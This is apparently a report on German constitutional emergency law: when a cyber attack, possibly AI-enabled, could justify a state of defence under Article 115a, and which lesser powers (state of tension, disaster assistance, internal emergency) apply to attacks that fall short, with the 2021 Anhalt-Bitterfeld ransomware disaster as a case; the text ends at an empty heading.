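# Thresholds for emergency powers after cyber attacks, from Germany's state of defence to AI-enabled incidents

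## What are emergency powers, and what is Germany's state of defence?

Emergency powers are powers that a state may use only once someone with authority has found that a crisis exists. Most constitutions provide for them. Germany's strongest emergency powers apply in a state of defence (Verteidigungsfall), which Article 115a of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, provides for in case of an armed attack on German territory. Parliament added this provision in 1968, during the Cold War. Most German constitutional lawyers now hold that a cyber attack can also justify a state of defence, but only if it destabilises the country so severely that it threatens the existence of the state.

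That view also bears on AI-enabled attacks, which are cyber attacks in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, with or without a human directing it. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, together with the software that runs it. After a serious AI-enabled attack, a government may want to act against the AI system as well as the attacker, for instance by ordering the developer to restrict the system or switch it off. Should the government have to wait until the existence of the state is at stake, as under the German rule, or should a lesser harm be enough?

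### The parts of an emergency power

In ordinary government, bills go through two chambers, judges rule on detentions, and regional governments run their own police. This process is slow by design, and some dangers develop too quickly for it. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer on constitution-building, lists the usual aims of emergency provisions as protecting national security and lives, keeping essential services working, directing relief to where people need it most, and returning to normal. To achieve these aims, a government may limit some rights, concentrate decisions in the central executive and even delay elections.

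About 90 per cent of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024). At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments did so in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt call emergency provisions paradoxical because they are meant to restore the constitutional order by temporarily suspending it.

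Bjørnskov and Voigt reduce the design of any emergency regime to six questions: what conditions must hold, who may declare the emergency, who may end it, who checks that the government's acts are legal, who uses the powers, and what the powers are. This report uses the following terms to discuss these questions. The *trigger* is the full set of conditions for using a power, including who decides (the *decider*) and on what evidence. The *threshold* is the part of the trigger that sets how grave the harm or danger must be. *Emergency measures* are the acts that become lawful once the trigger is met. *Duration* is how long the measures may last and who can end them, and *review* is who can examine them, during the emergency or afterwards.

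These parts can substitute for one another. A constitution can restrain a government by making an emergency hard to declare, requiring a second body to approve it, setting an expiry date or keeping the measures narrow. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a power is. A high threshold gives little protection if the person who wants the power also judges whether the danger is grave enough. That arrangement is not rare. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that 81 per cent of emergency constitutions in 2017 gave the head of state the right to declare an emergency, up from 59 per cent in 1950, although 56 per cent also required another body to approve.

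### Weimar and the amendments of 1968

The Weimar Constitution of 1919 set a loose threshold for emergency powers and left the decision to one person. Article 48 allowed the Reich President to take the measures he thought necessary when public security and order were seriously disturbed or in danger, and to suspend certain listed basic rights. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, President Hindenburg used it to issue a decree suspending civil liberties, and the National Socialist government ruled under that decree until 1945.

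The Basic Law of 1949 at first had no comparable regime. The Western Allies kept reserve powers, partly to protect their troops in West Germany, and made German emergency legislation a condition for giving them up. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament, passed the Emergency Acts (Notstandsgesetze) on 30 May 1968, and they took effect on 28 June. Christian Democrats and Social Democrats were then governing together and had the votes to amend the constitution, though 54 of their members voted against the acts, as did the Free Democrats. The dispute also contributed to a large protest movement outside parliament, which cited Weimar's Article 48 as its main argument against the acts.

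The drafters answered that argument with detailed rules. Jakab, in *German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency*, describes the present law as a "conscious counterpoint to the Weimar Republic" that nobody can fully explain without the earlier history. Germany has no general emergency clause and no comprehensive emergency statute. *Regelungen zum Staatsnotstand in Deutschland* (2023), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), lists six separate emergencies in the Basic Law, each with its own conditions and powers. They range from the state of defence, and the state of tension that may precede it, to regional disasters. Schwarz (2025) argues that the Basic Law is not a constitution for a state of exception and is meant to preserve its basic values even when an outside threat endangers the state's existence.

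Kai von Lewinski, a professor of public law at Passau, notes that scholars disagree on whether these detailed rules are exhaustive for external emergencies, because no provision settles the matter. If the rules are not exhaustive, a government in extreme danger might claim unwritten powers, though the rules were made so detailed largely to prevent this.

### How a state of defence begins

Article 115a of the Basic Law requires a finding that German territory is "under attack by armed force" or that such an attack is imminent, according to the English text on Legislationline, a legal database. The German word for this finding is Feststellung, a determination that a situation exists. The Bundestag votes on whether an armed attack has begun or is about to begin, not on whether emergency powers would be useful.

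In the normal procedure, the federal government must first apply for the finding before the Bundestag can act. The Bundestag must then approve it by two thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must also be a majority of all its members, which is at least 316 in the present chamber of 630. If only 450 members voted, 300 votes would be two thirds, but the motion would still fail because it needs 316. If every member voted, it would need 420 votes, so 211 opponents could block it. The Bundesrat, which is made up of members of the governments of the sixteen Länder (federal states), must also consent. The Federal President then promulgates the finding in the Federal Law Gazette, or by other means if the gazette would take too long.

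Under paragraph 2, if the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the Joint Committee (Gemeinsamer Ausschuss) makes the finding instead, again by two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of its members. The committee is a permanent emergency parliament that does not meet regularly in peacetime. According to *Funktionsweise des Parlaments in Kriegszeiten* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, it has 48 members: 32 from the Bundestag, in proportion to the strength of the parliamentary groups, and one Bundesrat member for each Land. Members of the federal government may not sit on it, and the Länder representatives on the committee take no instructions from their governments. Even in peacetime, the federal government must keep the committee informed of its plans for a state of defence, so that its members are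 already familiar with the subject.

Paragraph 4 covers cases where even the committee cannot act. If an armed attack is under way and the competent federal bodies are in no position to make the finding at once, the law treats it as made and promulgated at the moment the attack began. The Federal President announces that moment as soon as circumstances permit. An imminent attack can justify an ordinary finding, but not this deemed one. Because the deemed finding needs no government application or two-thirds majority, which could filter out doubtful cases, it depends on whether what has happened counts as "armed force". That is much harder to judge from a failed power grid than from tanks crossing the border.

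### What changes

Some consequences follow automatically when the state of defence is promulgated. Command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor, and conscription, which Germany suspended in 2011, comes back into force. Soldiers may protect civilian sites and direct traffic as far as their defence mission requires. If the term of the Bundestag or a Land parliament would expire during the state of defence, it continues until six months after the state of defence ends. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag while the state of defence lasts.

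The federal government may also, as far as circumstances require, deploy the federal police throughout the country and instruct the Land governments and, in urgent cases, their authorities directly. It must report such steps without delay to the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the Joint Committee. If the federal bodies cannot avert the danger and a region has to act at once, the Land government may take the same steps within its own area, but the federal government can rescind them at any time.

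Other changes need a new law first. The federation may legislate on matters that normally belong to the Länder, with the Bundesrat's consent. A federal law may provisionally regulate compensation for expropriated property, and may reorganise public administration and finance if repelling the attack requires it. It may also extend the time the police can hold a person without a judge's decision from the end of the day after the arrest to at most four days, but only where no judge has been able to act within the normal time. Authorities may begin to apply some of these laws before a state of defence, to prepare for enforcement, but not the detention rule.

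Lawmaking speeds up in a state of defence. The government sends bills it calls urgent to the Bundestag and Bundesrat at the same time. The two chambers debate them in joint session, and the usual mediation procedure between them does not apply. Commentators disagree on whether the Bundesrat can still object to bills that do not need its consent. Jarass says it can, as do Grote and Schemmel, while Schmidt-Radefeldt and Robbers say it cannot, according to a 2025 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

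This list is restrained by international standards. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that 69 per cent of countries with emergency provisions allow basic rights to be suspended, and that most such constitutions permit press censorship. Articles 115a to 115l contain no general power to do either, though provisions elsewhere in the Basic Law, such as Article 12a on compulsory service, add burdens on individuals. Bjørnskov and Voigt also score constitutions on six criteria for how much freedom they leave the executive. Taken alone, the state of defence would get the strictest score on four of these, because the legislature makes the declaration, a second chamber approves it, war is the only ground, and parliament cannot be dissolved.

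### What stays protected, and how it ends

Article 115g forbids any impairment of the Federal Constitutional Court's status or functions. The Joint Committee may amend the statute governing the court only if the judges agree that the court needs the change to keep working. According to the 2023 overview by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, this is the only provision on the judiciary in the whole regime. Because the court keeps its ordinary jurisdiction, it can review the measures taken under the state of defence and can also hold that the Article 115a finding that triggered it was unconstitutional.

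The Joint Committee works under tighter limits than the parliament it replaces. During a state of defence, it can take over only if it finds, by the same double majority, that the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, and only if the business is too urgent to postpone. It then exercises the rights of both chambers, including electing a new chancellor if the office falls vacant, but it can remove a sitting chancellor only by electing a successor with two thirds of its members. It may not amend the Basic Law or suspend any part of it, transfer sovereign powers to the European Union or other international bodies, or redraw the Länder. Its role ends as soon as a quorate Bundestag assembles, and Bundestag members have a duty to try to bring that about. The Bundestag can repeal the committee's laws at any time with the Bundesrat's consent. Any still in force lapse no later than six months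 after the state of defence ends.

A state of defence is easier to end than to start. The Bundestag may declare it over at any time with the Bundesrat's consent, and Article 115l does not require a two-thirds majority. The Bundesrat can force the Bundestag to decide whether to end it. If the conditions for the original finding no longer exist, the two chambers must end the state of defence without delay.

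The state of defence has no fixed expiry date, however. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that by 2017 about 36 per cent of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension. They also cite legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority the longer an emergency lasts. Germany relies instead on a legal duty to end the emergency, which falls on the same bodies whose terms the emergency prolongs. This may be a minor weakness in an invasion, since everyone can see when the fighting stops. The end of a cyber attack is harder to see, because an intruder may still be inside a network long after services have resumed.

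Germany has never been in a state of defence, so no court has had the chance to review a finding that one exists. Lawyers base their arguments about the reach of Article 115a on its text, the parliamentary papers of 1968 and the commentaries. APuZ's *Gesellschaft im Ernstfall* (2026), an issue of a German political journal on society in an emergency, describes renewed open debate about preparing for one after what it calls a carefree phase. Those preparations include both military and civil defence. Civil defence has to keep the government functioning, protect the population and businesses, and maintain the supply of essential goods and services, many of which a hacker can disrupt from abroad.

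## When would a cyber attack justify a state of defence?

A cyber attack can justify a state of defence only if it meets the same conditions as any other attack. Under Article 115a, an attacker must be using armed force against German territory or be about to do so. Constitutional lawyers add that the attack must be grave enough to endanger the existence of the state. For cyber attacks, the armed force condition is harder to apply than the gravity condition, because an attacker can now do enormous damage without physically breaking anything.

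### The existential threshold

The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) says an attack must have a certain quality and intensity, a requirement that does not appear in the text of the Basic Law. Its paper *Das Notstandsrecht im Lichte des Krieges in der Ukraine* (2023) examines whether the war in Ukraine could activate Germany's emergency provisions. The service measures an attack's gravity by whether it amounts to an "existenzgefährdende Destabilisierung des Staatswesens", a destabilisation of the state that endangers its existence. It applies this threshold to attacks of every kind.

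According to Katja Gelinsky's article on the state of defence, part of a series about the Basic Law on the Bundestag's website, the prevailing opinion is that neither a cyber attack nor a terrorist attack confined to one time and place is enough, unless the resulting destabilisation puts the state's existence at risk. This applies the general requirement for a state of defence to cyber attacks, rather than setting a stricter one for them. The requirement excludes limited attacks whatever the weapon, so a short exchange of fire at the border would not be enough either.

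Under this rule, a cyber attack can justify a state of defence only if it threatens the existence of the state and meets the other conditions of Article 115a. Summaries of the rule easily omit those other conditions, which makes the existential threshold sound like the whole test.

Lawyers have not agreed on how much destabilisation endangers a state. Since the danger must be to the body politic as a whole, deaths and financial losses seem to matter mainly as evidence of whether parliament, the government, the courts and the administration can still function, and whether people still follow their decisions. The state only has to be in danger, not already collapsing.

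Such a high threshold is appropriate because a state of defence makes all of Germany's emergency laws applicable at once. Parliament cannot use it to activate only the two or three powers needed to respond to a particular attack.

### How firm the rule is

No parliament or court has tested this rule. In their 2023 paper, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found no state practice or constitutional judgments on any of the other 1968 emergency provisions either, and they call the regime largely "academic". The rule comes from the commentaries, reference works that explain the Basic Law article by article. Commentaries are not binding, but the service thinks that where most of them agree, they can shape how state bodies will act. The service's own papers are not binding either, and they do not represent the Bundestag's view.

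The Bundestag could find that a state of defence exists after an attack that most commentators consider too minor to qualify. If someone brought a case, the Federal Constitutional Court would have to decide whether the Bundestag had read the Basic Law correctly.

How closely the court would review the finding probably depends on which part is challenged. Judges generally defer to politicians' predictions about national security. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, following the commentator Depenheuer, expect the court to review a state of tension, the stage before a state of defence, only for abuse, because the Basic Law does not define it in terms that judges could apply to the facts. Article 115a does define a state of defence, and in their view this definition binds parliament and narrows its room for judgement.

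It seems to follow that the court could decide for itself whether "armed force" can include a purely digital attack, because that is a question about what the constitution means. It would be more hesitant to second-guess parliament on whether an attack was imminent. The existential threshold falls somewhere in between, because it is a legal concept but applying it requires a political judgement about how close the country is to breakdown.

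### What counts as armed force

In February 2021, the German federal government told parliament that, as it had repeatedly stated, cyber operations fall under the same international and constitutional law as other operations (Bundesregierung, 2021). In a second answer that May, it said that general rules, including the basic provisions of the UN Charter, also apply in cyberspace, alongside specific agreements such as the Convention on Cybercrime (Bundesregierung, 2021).

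Two terms in the UN Charter resemble the wording of Article 115a. Article 2(4) forbids states from using "force" against each other, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself by force against an "armed attack". Lawyers apply both terms to cyber operations through the scale and effects test, in which they judge whether an operation's extent and results match those of conventional force. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "scale and effects" in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) to distinguish armed attacks from lesser border incidents.

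A cyber operation counts as "force" only if it causes physical destruction on a considerable scale, according to *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Operations whose effects stay within cyberspace are probably not force. The service wrote the paper after the government introduced a cybersecurity bill in June 2026. It covers what Germany may do to foreign computers when responding to an attack, but the same standard applies whoever carries out the operation.

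The legal scholar Barczak, quoted in the paper, accepts that the meaning of "armed attack" can develop beyond the kinds of attack that states had in mind in 1945. To prevent abuse of the right of self-defence, however, he requires a cyber attack to be functionally equivalent to a conventional one, with considerable harm to people and property and the destruction of critical infrastructure. He expects this only in exceptional cases. Even advanced persistent threats (long-running intrusions by skilled and well-resourced groups) normally do not meet this threshold.

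Germany adopted the scale and effects test for both terms in its 2021 position paper on international law in cyberspace. The government wants to judge each case individually, based on factors such as how severe and immediate the effects are, how deeply the attacker has intruded and how well organised the operation is. The international lawyer Bothe had recommended the same test to the Bundestag's defence committee in 2016.

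Article 115a uses a third term, Waffengewalt, which the usual English translation renders as "armed force". The terms run together easily. Bothe uses the word Waffengewalt to explain the Charter, while the research service's 2023 paper uses "bewaffneter Angriff", the German for "armed attack", to explain Article 115a. The three terms nevertheless do different jobs:

| Term | Source | What it decides | What a cyber attack must do |
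|---|---|---|---|
| Force | UN Charter, Article 2(4) | What states may not do to each other | Cause physical destruction on a considerable scale |
| Armed attack | UN Charter, Article 51 | When a state may use force in self-defence | Match a conventional armed attack, which for Barczak means serious harm to people and property and the destruction of critical infrastructure |
| Armed force (Waffengewalt) | Basic Law, Article 115a | When Germany may switch to its strongest emergency rules | No agreed test, but prevailing opinion also requires a threat to the existence of the state |

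The Charter's terms limit violence between states, and reading them loosely could start a war. The term in Article 115a limits a transfer of power within Germany, and reading it loosely would endanger parliament, the Länder and individual rights. Both dangers are good reasons for a strict reading, but they are different, so deciding whether a cyber attack meets the Charter's terms does not settle whether it meets the term in Article 115a. A state of defence gives Germany no right to strike back abroad, and Germany can have a right of self-defence without being in a state of defence.

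### A collapse without destruction

Suppose attackers corrupt the systems banks use to settle payments with one another. Cards stop working, wages and pensions do not arrive, and shops can take only the cash customers already have. After a few weeks the government might struggle to keep order and supply people with food, so the attack could well cross the existential threshold. But the attackers have probably not used force under the scale and effects test, because they destroyed nothing outside their target's computers.

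Whether Article 115a covers this attack depends on whether armed force and a threat to the state are separate requirements. If they are, the attack does not qualify, however serious the threat, because it does not meet the armed force requirement. The article's wording supports this reading, as does its history, since the drafters of 1968 were deliberately moving away from Weimar's loose wording.

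On the other reading, the threat to the state helps to show that the attackers used armed force. If they do to the country what an invading army would do, their choice of tool should not matter. Barczak's idea of a functional equivalent gives this reading some support, although he also requires physical harm. The prevailing opinion, as Gelinsky describes it, does not settle the matter because it does not distinguish cyber attacks that destroy equipment from those that only disable it.

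The answer may also depend heavily on whether indirect harm counts. If pharmacies cannot pay for insulin and patients die, the attack has indirectly caused physical harm. According to Bothe, whether a cyber attack is comparable to armed force depends mainly on the extent of its effects. Lawyers who count indirect deaths could therefore treat the payments attack as meeting the test. They would then need to explain how indirect a death can be and still count, because almost any long disruption of a modern economy eventually causes deaths.

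Conversely, malware that makes a chemical plant explode and kills fifty people looks like force, and perhaps like an armed attack, but it would clearly not justify a state of defence, because the German state would be as stable afterwards as before. Scale and effects mostly measure physical harm, whereas the existential threshold measures political breakdown, and a cyber attack can easily cause either one alone.

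### Where and when

Article 115a requires an attack on the federal territory. An attack on an ally or on German troops abroad does not meet this requirement, even if it leads to war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time, but Germany activated none of its domestic emergency provisions.

It makes sense to locate a cyber attack by where the harm occurs, since the commands may pass through computers anywhere in the world. By that measure, hackers who use servers in Brazil to shut down the waterworks in Hamburg are attacking German territory. An attack on a data centre in Ireland that holds German authorities' records is a harder case, because it would hit machines abroad but have consequences in Germany. The drafters of 1968 had troops and aircraft in mind, and their wording does not resolve such a case.

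Germany's parliament can declare a state of defence before an attack begins if the attack is imminent, which commentators take to mean a probability "bordering on certainty". For a state of tension, they require only a considerable probability. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages applied the stricter standard in February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine. They concluded that, despite Russia's nuclear threats, no attack on German territory was imminent and the conditions for a state of defence were not yet met.

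It is hard to be nearly certain that a cyber attack is imminent. An army preparing to invade has to move troops and fuel, which satellites can see, but an intruder in a power company's network may look the same the evening before an attack as in the previous two years. Finding the intruder's malware shows that someone could attack, but not whether or when they will. An intercepted order might supply the missing evidence, though most members of the Bundestag would then have to vote on intelligence they could not examine themselves. In most cases, a finding that a state of defence exists would probably come only after the attack had begun.

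### Who is attacking?

Article 115a does not specify who the attacker must be. Lawyers class the state of defence as an external emergency, so the threat must come from outside Germany, but not necessarily from a government. The prevailing opinion also implies that terrorists could trigger a state of defence, because it rules out only those attacks that are confined to one time and place.

Other parts of the law have similarly been interpreted to cover non-state attackers. In its 2021 position paper, Germany accepts that such groups can carry out armed attacks, and refers to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Article 26 of the Basic Law forbids acts intended to disturb peace between nations, and commentators also apply it to international terrorist organisations. *Auslandseinsatz der Bundeswehr gegen den grenzüberschreitenden Terrorismus* (2005), an article in an international law journal, argues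 that terrorist threats partly blur the line between internal and external security, and that the Basic Law already allows Germany to use its armed forces in many such situations.

In practice, the authorities still sort cyber attacks by type of attacker. According to the 2026 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, military cyber defence (Cyberverteidigung) is in principle directed at other states. Civilian cyber defence (Cyberabwehr) is directed mainly at non-state actors and treats them much as police law treats anyone who endangers public safety. Civilian authorities, in the first place those of the Länder, are therefore responsible for dealing with a criminal gang that paralyses hospitals. A gang able to threaten the existence of the state would not fit this division well.

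Parliament may not need to identify the attacker to make a finding under Article 115a. It could conclude that a foreign attack was under way while investigators still disagreed about which foreign service was responsible. But it would have to rule out an accident, since a faulty software update can cause the same failures as malware. It would also have to rule out a purely domestic attack, which the Basic Law covers in separate rules on internal emergencies.

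Attribution matters far more once Germany wants to respond. Attackers can work through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, so that investigators see only an innocent owner's address. Even the correct address does not show who was at the keyboard or for whom that person worked, as the researcher Schmoldt, quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, points out. If Germany followed a false trail and caused large-scale physical destruction in an uninvolved country, it could itself breach the ban on force and could not plead self-defence. A long investigation lowers that risk, but an internet industry association warned in 2026 that the response may then come too late to have the close connection with the attack that international law requires.

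Some governments tolerate hackers without directing them. Bothe notes that international law requires a state to take due care that nobody uses its territory to harm other states, including through cyber attacks. Germany could hold a government responsible for neglecting this duty, but that breach alone would not turn the hackers' work into an armed attack by the government.

### Heinemann's call to clarify "defence"

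In November 2026, contributors to Verfassungsblog, a German forum for constitutional lawyers, disagreed about whether the existing categories still suit the threats facing Germany. Heinemann (2026) argues in *Verteidigung im Schattenkrieg* that Russia is already waging a shadow war against NATO's European members, above all Germany. He finds German constitutional scholars surprisingly unprepared for the basic questions this raises, and wants them to clarify what counts as defence. He asks whether Germany would otherwise be treating the shadow war as a police problem, an approach he sees in recent aviation security legislation.

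Defence (Verteidigung) is a wider concept than the state of defence. It helps determine when the armed forces may act, and they may have to defend the country before parliament has made any finding under Article 115a. A broader definition of defence could allow soldiers to respond to sabotage or hacking without changing the existential threshold for a state of defence. But Heinemann's criticism also applies to that threshold, because an attacker who knows where it lies can stay just below it for years. No German court has decided whether many small attacks can add up to one large one, though NATO accepts this in principle for cyber attacks.

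Lüeße and Heyn (2026), in *Hybride Kriegsführung oder subkutane Angriffe?*, see a systematic campaign to destabilise German society through what they call subcutaneous attacks, which they define by the attacker's intent rather than the means. This definition is useful for recognising that a cut cable, a hacked database and a false rumour may belong to the same campaign, but it would make a poor trigger for a state of defence. A foreign government can intend to destabilise Germany and fail completely, and emergency powers are hard to justify when there is nothing for them to repair or prevent.

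Groh (2026) argues the opposite in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, writing about drones, including one that carried explosives in an attack on Leipzig's airport. She thinks German security law is in good shape, provided that the police and the armed forces practise for crises together. She rejects both a broader reading of defence and an amendment to the Basic Law. Her argument fits most cyber attacks, where technicians and police are more useful than soldiers, but is weaker when an attack overwhelms the civilian authorities.

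Heinemann has good reason to ask for clarity, since nobody can yet say whether an attack like the one on the payment system would count as armed force. But clarifying the law need not mean widening it. Lawyers could settle the question by deciding that such an attack does not count, and parliament would then know that it needed other powers.

### Two test cases

In 2015 hackers broke into the Bundestag's computer network and stole a large amount of data, including members' emails. The Green parliamentary group's *Sicherheitsoffensive gegen hybride Bedrohungen jetzt* (2025) counts the attack among the early signs of a decade of increasingly open aggression and describes the target as the heart of German democracy. Prosecutors eventually traced the attack to Russian military intelligence and obtained an arrest warrant for a suspect in 2020.

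The attack hit German territory and came from outside, but it easily fails the other tests. The hackers copied information and disrupted a network, which is espionage, not armed force. Parliament went on meeting and passing laws, so nothing suggests that the existence of the state was in danger. The target's symbolic importance doesn't change either point. Identifying the attackers in the first week would not have helped, because what they did would still not have justified a state of defence.

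A national power failure would come much closer to justifying a state of defence. If a foreign state's hackers cut off electricity across Germany for three weeks in January, mobile networks and petrol stations would stop working within hours or days, and many homes would lose heating and running water. Hospitals could run on generators only as long as they kept receiving fuel. People would die, and local authorities would lose contact with the governments that are supposed to direct them. By the second week, few lawyers would dispute that the destabilisation threatened the existence of the state.

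Whether the attack counts as armed force depends on how the hackers caused the blackout. If they destroyed generators and large transformers, the physical damage would resemble that of a bombing campaign, and the attack would probably pass the scale and effects test. If they only locked the operators out of their control computers, the grid would still be intact, and lawyers would have to rely on the deaths and other indirect harm to argue that it was armed force. Their argument would be stronger than in the payments example, because cold, thirst and failing hospital equipment follow directly from the loss of power, but it would still be open to challenge.

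Timing is another difficulty, because Article 115a requires an attack that is still going on or about to begin, and a cyber attack can be over in minutes while its consequences last for weeks. As long as the hackers remain in the network and keep undoing the repairs, Germany is plainly under attack. If they left on the first day and engineers are waiting for new transformers, one could argue that the attack has ended and that Germany is dealing with a disaster. Parliament could answer that the harm is still growing and that the attackers might return, but the possibility of their return would fall well short of near-certainty.

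The Bundestag would also have to decide when to vote. On the first morning, it might be unclear whether an attack or a technical fault was the cause, and a failure lasting a few hours would not threaten the state. Once engineers warned that repairs would take weeks, parliament could reasonably consider the expected consequences. But it would need evidence of a foreign attack as well as a credible forecast, and its members would be trying to assemble in a country without trains, phones or fuel. Until parliament determined that a state of defence existed, the government would have to rely on its ordinary powers and the lesser emergency provisions.

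## What can Germany do about a cyber attack that falls short?

Most serious cyber attacks would fall well below the existential threshold, but Germany has other powers to respond to them. In their 2023 paper on the war in Ukraine, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe the rules for external threats as a series of escalating steps, with the state of defence as the highest. Separate rules cover disasters and internal emergencies, and ordinary police law applies throughout. One attack can meet the conditions for several steps at once.

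| Step | When it applies | Who decides | What it allows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of defence (Article 115a) | Armed attack on German territory, under way or imminent, that endangers the state's existence | Bundestag by two thirds, with the Bundesrat's consent | All emergency laws at once | Bundestag and Bundesrat declare it over |
| State of tension (Article 80a) | Severe international conflict with a considerable probability of armed attack | Bundestag, by two thirds of the votes cast | Emergency laws tied to Article 80a; soldiers may guard civilian sites and direct traffic | Bundestag can demand the repeal of any measure |
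| Consent case (Article 80a) | Disputed, but probably a less severe conflict | Bundestag, usually by simple majority | Only the emergency laws that the Bundestag selects | Bundestag can demand repeal |
| Alliance clause (Article 80a) | Decision by an alliance body, in practice NATO's council | Federal cabinet, by agreeing to that decision | Emergency laws within the scope of the decision, except the most intrusive | A majority of all Bundestag members can demand repeal |
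| Internal emergency (Article 91) | Impending danger to the existence or the free democratic order of the federation or a Land | The affected Land, or the federal government if the Land cannot or will not act | Police from other Länder, federal police and, as a last resort, soldiers | Federal orders end with the danger, or earlier if the Bundesrat demands it |
| Disaster assistance (Article 35) | Natural disaster or particularly serious accident | The affected Land, or the federal government if several Länder are in danger | Police and equipment from elsewhere, and the armed forces | Federal measures end with the danger, or earlier if the Bundesrat demands it |
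| Ordinary policing | Danger to public safety | The responsible authority, usually in a Land | Whatever police statutes permit | The danger passes or a court intervenes |

### Laws kept in a drawer

The state of tension, the consent case and the alliance clause all activate what Germans call drawer laws (Schubladengesetze). Parliament passed these laws in the normal way and they are public, but they have no effect on citizens until one of the external emergencies applies. They let the authorities manage road, rail, sea and air transport, allocate electricity, ration fuel and keep workers in vital jobs. The rules on electricity and fuel could be very useful after an attack on the power grid.

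These laws are of limited use, however. Some date from the 1960s, and in early 2023 the interior ministry was leading a revision of them. The authorities must try to buy what they need on the open market before they use compulsion. The laws also deal with shortages rather than their causes, so they could help a city get through a blackout but would not remove the hackers from the grid operator's network.

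The Bundestag can declare a state of tension with two thirds of the votes cast and without the Bundesrat's consent. According to most commentators, members of the Bundestag can propose the vote without an application from the government. Commentators require both a considerable probability of armed attack and a severe foreign policy conflict with heightened international tensions. They do not consider a lasting background danger like that of the Cold War sufficient. The constitutional lawyer Klaus Stern thought that nobody could define the necessary degree of threat in advance and that parliament had to decide. The two-thirds requirement partly makes up for this vagueness.

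For a state of tension, the damage from a cyber attack therefore matters less than whether it suggests that an armed attack is coming. A criminal gang could paralyse a hundred hospitals without making an armed attack more likely. But a harmless intrusion into railway signalling might support a finding that a state of tension exists if a hostile state was also moving troops towards Germany.

The consent case lets the Bundestag activate individual laws without declaring a state of tension, a step that might alarm the public or escalate the conflict. A simple majority is normally enough. A two-thirds majority is needed only for certain burdens under Article 12a, which covers compulsory service and limits on leaving a job. Some commentators require the same conditions as for a state of tension, but most recent commentaries accept a less severe conflict and a less certain prediction of an attack.

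Of the external emergencies, the consent case is the best suited to a cyber attack, because parliament could activate only the electricity rules. But it still requires some danger of armed attack from abroad, so it would not cover a blackout caused by criminals. Using it would also draw more attention than its design suggests. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages point out that parliament would be activating the emergency constitution for the first time and would have to weigh the signal this would send against the practical benefit.

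The alliance clause could matter if hackers crippled an ally rather than Germany. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyber attack can trigger its mutual defence clause. A decision by NATO's council can activate emergency powers in Germany only if the federal cabinet agrees. The Bundestag does not have to vote first, but a majority of its members can cancel the resulting measures at any time. The most intrusive measures, such as restrictions on basic rights, still need the Bundestag's approval through one of the other procedures.

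### Disasters and internal emergencies

Germany can use Articles 35 and 91 without a foreign enemy or a forecast of war. Under Article 35, all federal and Land authorities must assist one another, even when there is no emergency. A Land can also ask for federal police in cases of particular importance, such as very large demonstrations, if its own police could not cope without them. After a natural disaster or a particularly serious accident, it can request soldiers, police from other Länder, and staff and equipment from other administrations.

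According to the 2023 overview by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the disaster rules cover floods, plane crashes and terrorist attacks. Terrorist attacks are deliberate, so it seems that a cyber attack can also count as an accident under these rules if its consequences are serious enough. When several Länder are in danger, the federal government can order other Länder to lend police and can deploy the federal police and the armed forces to support the police. In a national blackout, it could therefore send help on the first day, without first settling whether the hackers had used armed force.

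Article 91 also covers threats to the state's existence, but its consequences are far weaker than those of Article 115a. It does not mention armed force, and a danger to a single Land or to the free democratic order is enough to trigger it. An attack that stopped all bank payments for weeks might therefore satisfy Article 91 even if it did not count as an armed attack. Lawyers class an Article 91 emergency as internal, although the article does not require the danger to come from inside Germany.

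Article 91 mainly provides police officers, who could guard shops and cash deliveries but could not restore the payment system. If the police are not enough, the federal government can send soldiers to protect civilian sites and to fight organised insurgents armed with military weapons, a description that does not fit hackers. Either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can end such a deployment.

### The disaster in Anhalt-Bitterfeld

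One German district has already declared a disaster because of a cyber attack. On 6 July 2021, Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a district of about 157,000 people in Saxony-Anhalt, discovered that attackers had got into its network and encrypted its data with ransomware. The administration shut down its systems and could no longer pay social benefits or register vehicles. Staff lost access to their email and files. The district refused to pay the ransom, and the attackers published some of the data they had stolen.

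On 9 July, the head of the district declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyber attack. He relied on Saxony-Anhalt's disaster protection law, which is separate from the emergency provisions of the Basic Law. The state law applies when an emergency endangers the lives, health or vital supplies of many people, or considerable property, and the response needs a single command. The missing benefit payments were the strongest argument for the declaration, because some residents depended on them for food and rent.

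The declaration put the response under one command, let the district buy equipment faster and made it easier to bring in outside help. Federal and Land specialists and soldiers from the armed forces' cyber units came to assist. The district ended the state of disaster on 31 January 2022, almost seven months after declaring it, and was still rebuilding its systems afterwards.

A single local official could declare this emergency and keep it in force for more than half a year without a parliamentary vote. That was tolerable because the measures were mostly faster purchasing and extra staff, but it would have been alarming if he could have detained people or shut down companies. The case also suggests that a cyber emergency can last as long as the repairs, even when the attack is over within days.

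### Who may fight the hackers?

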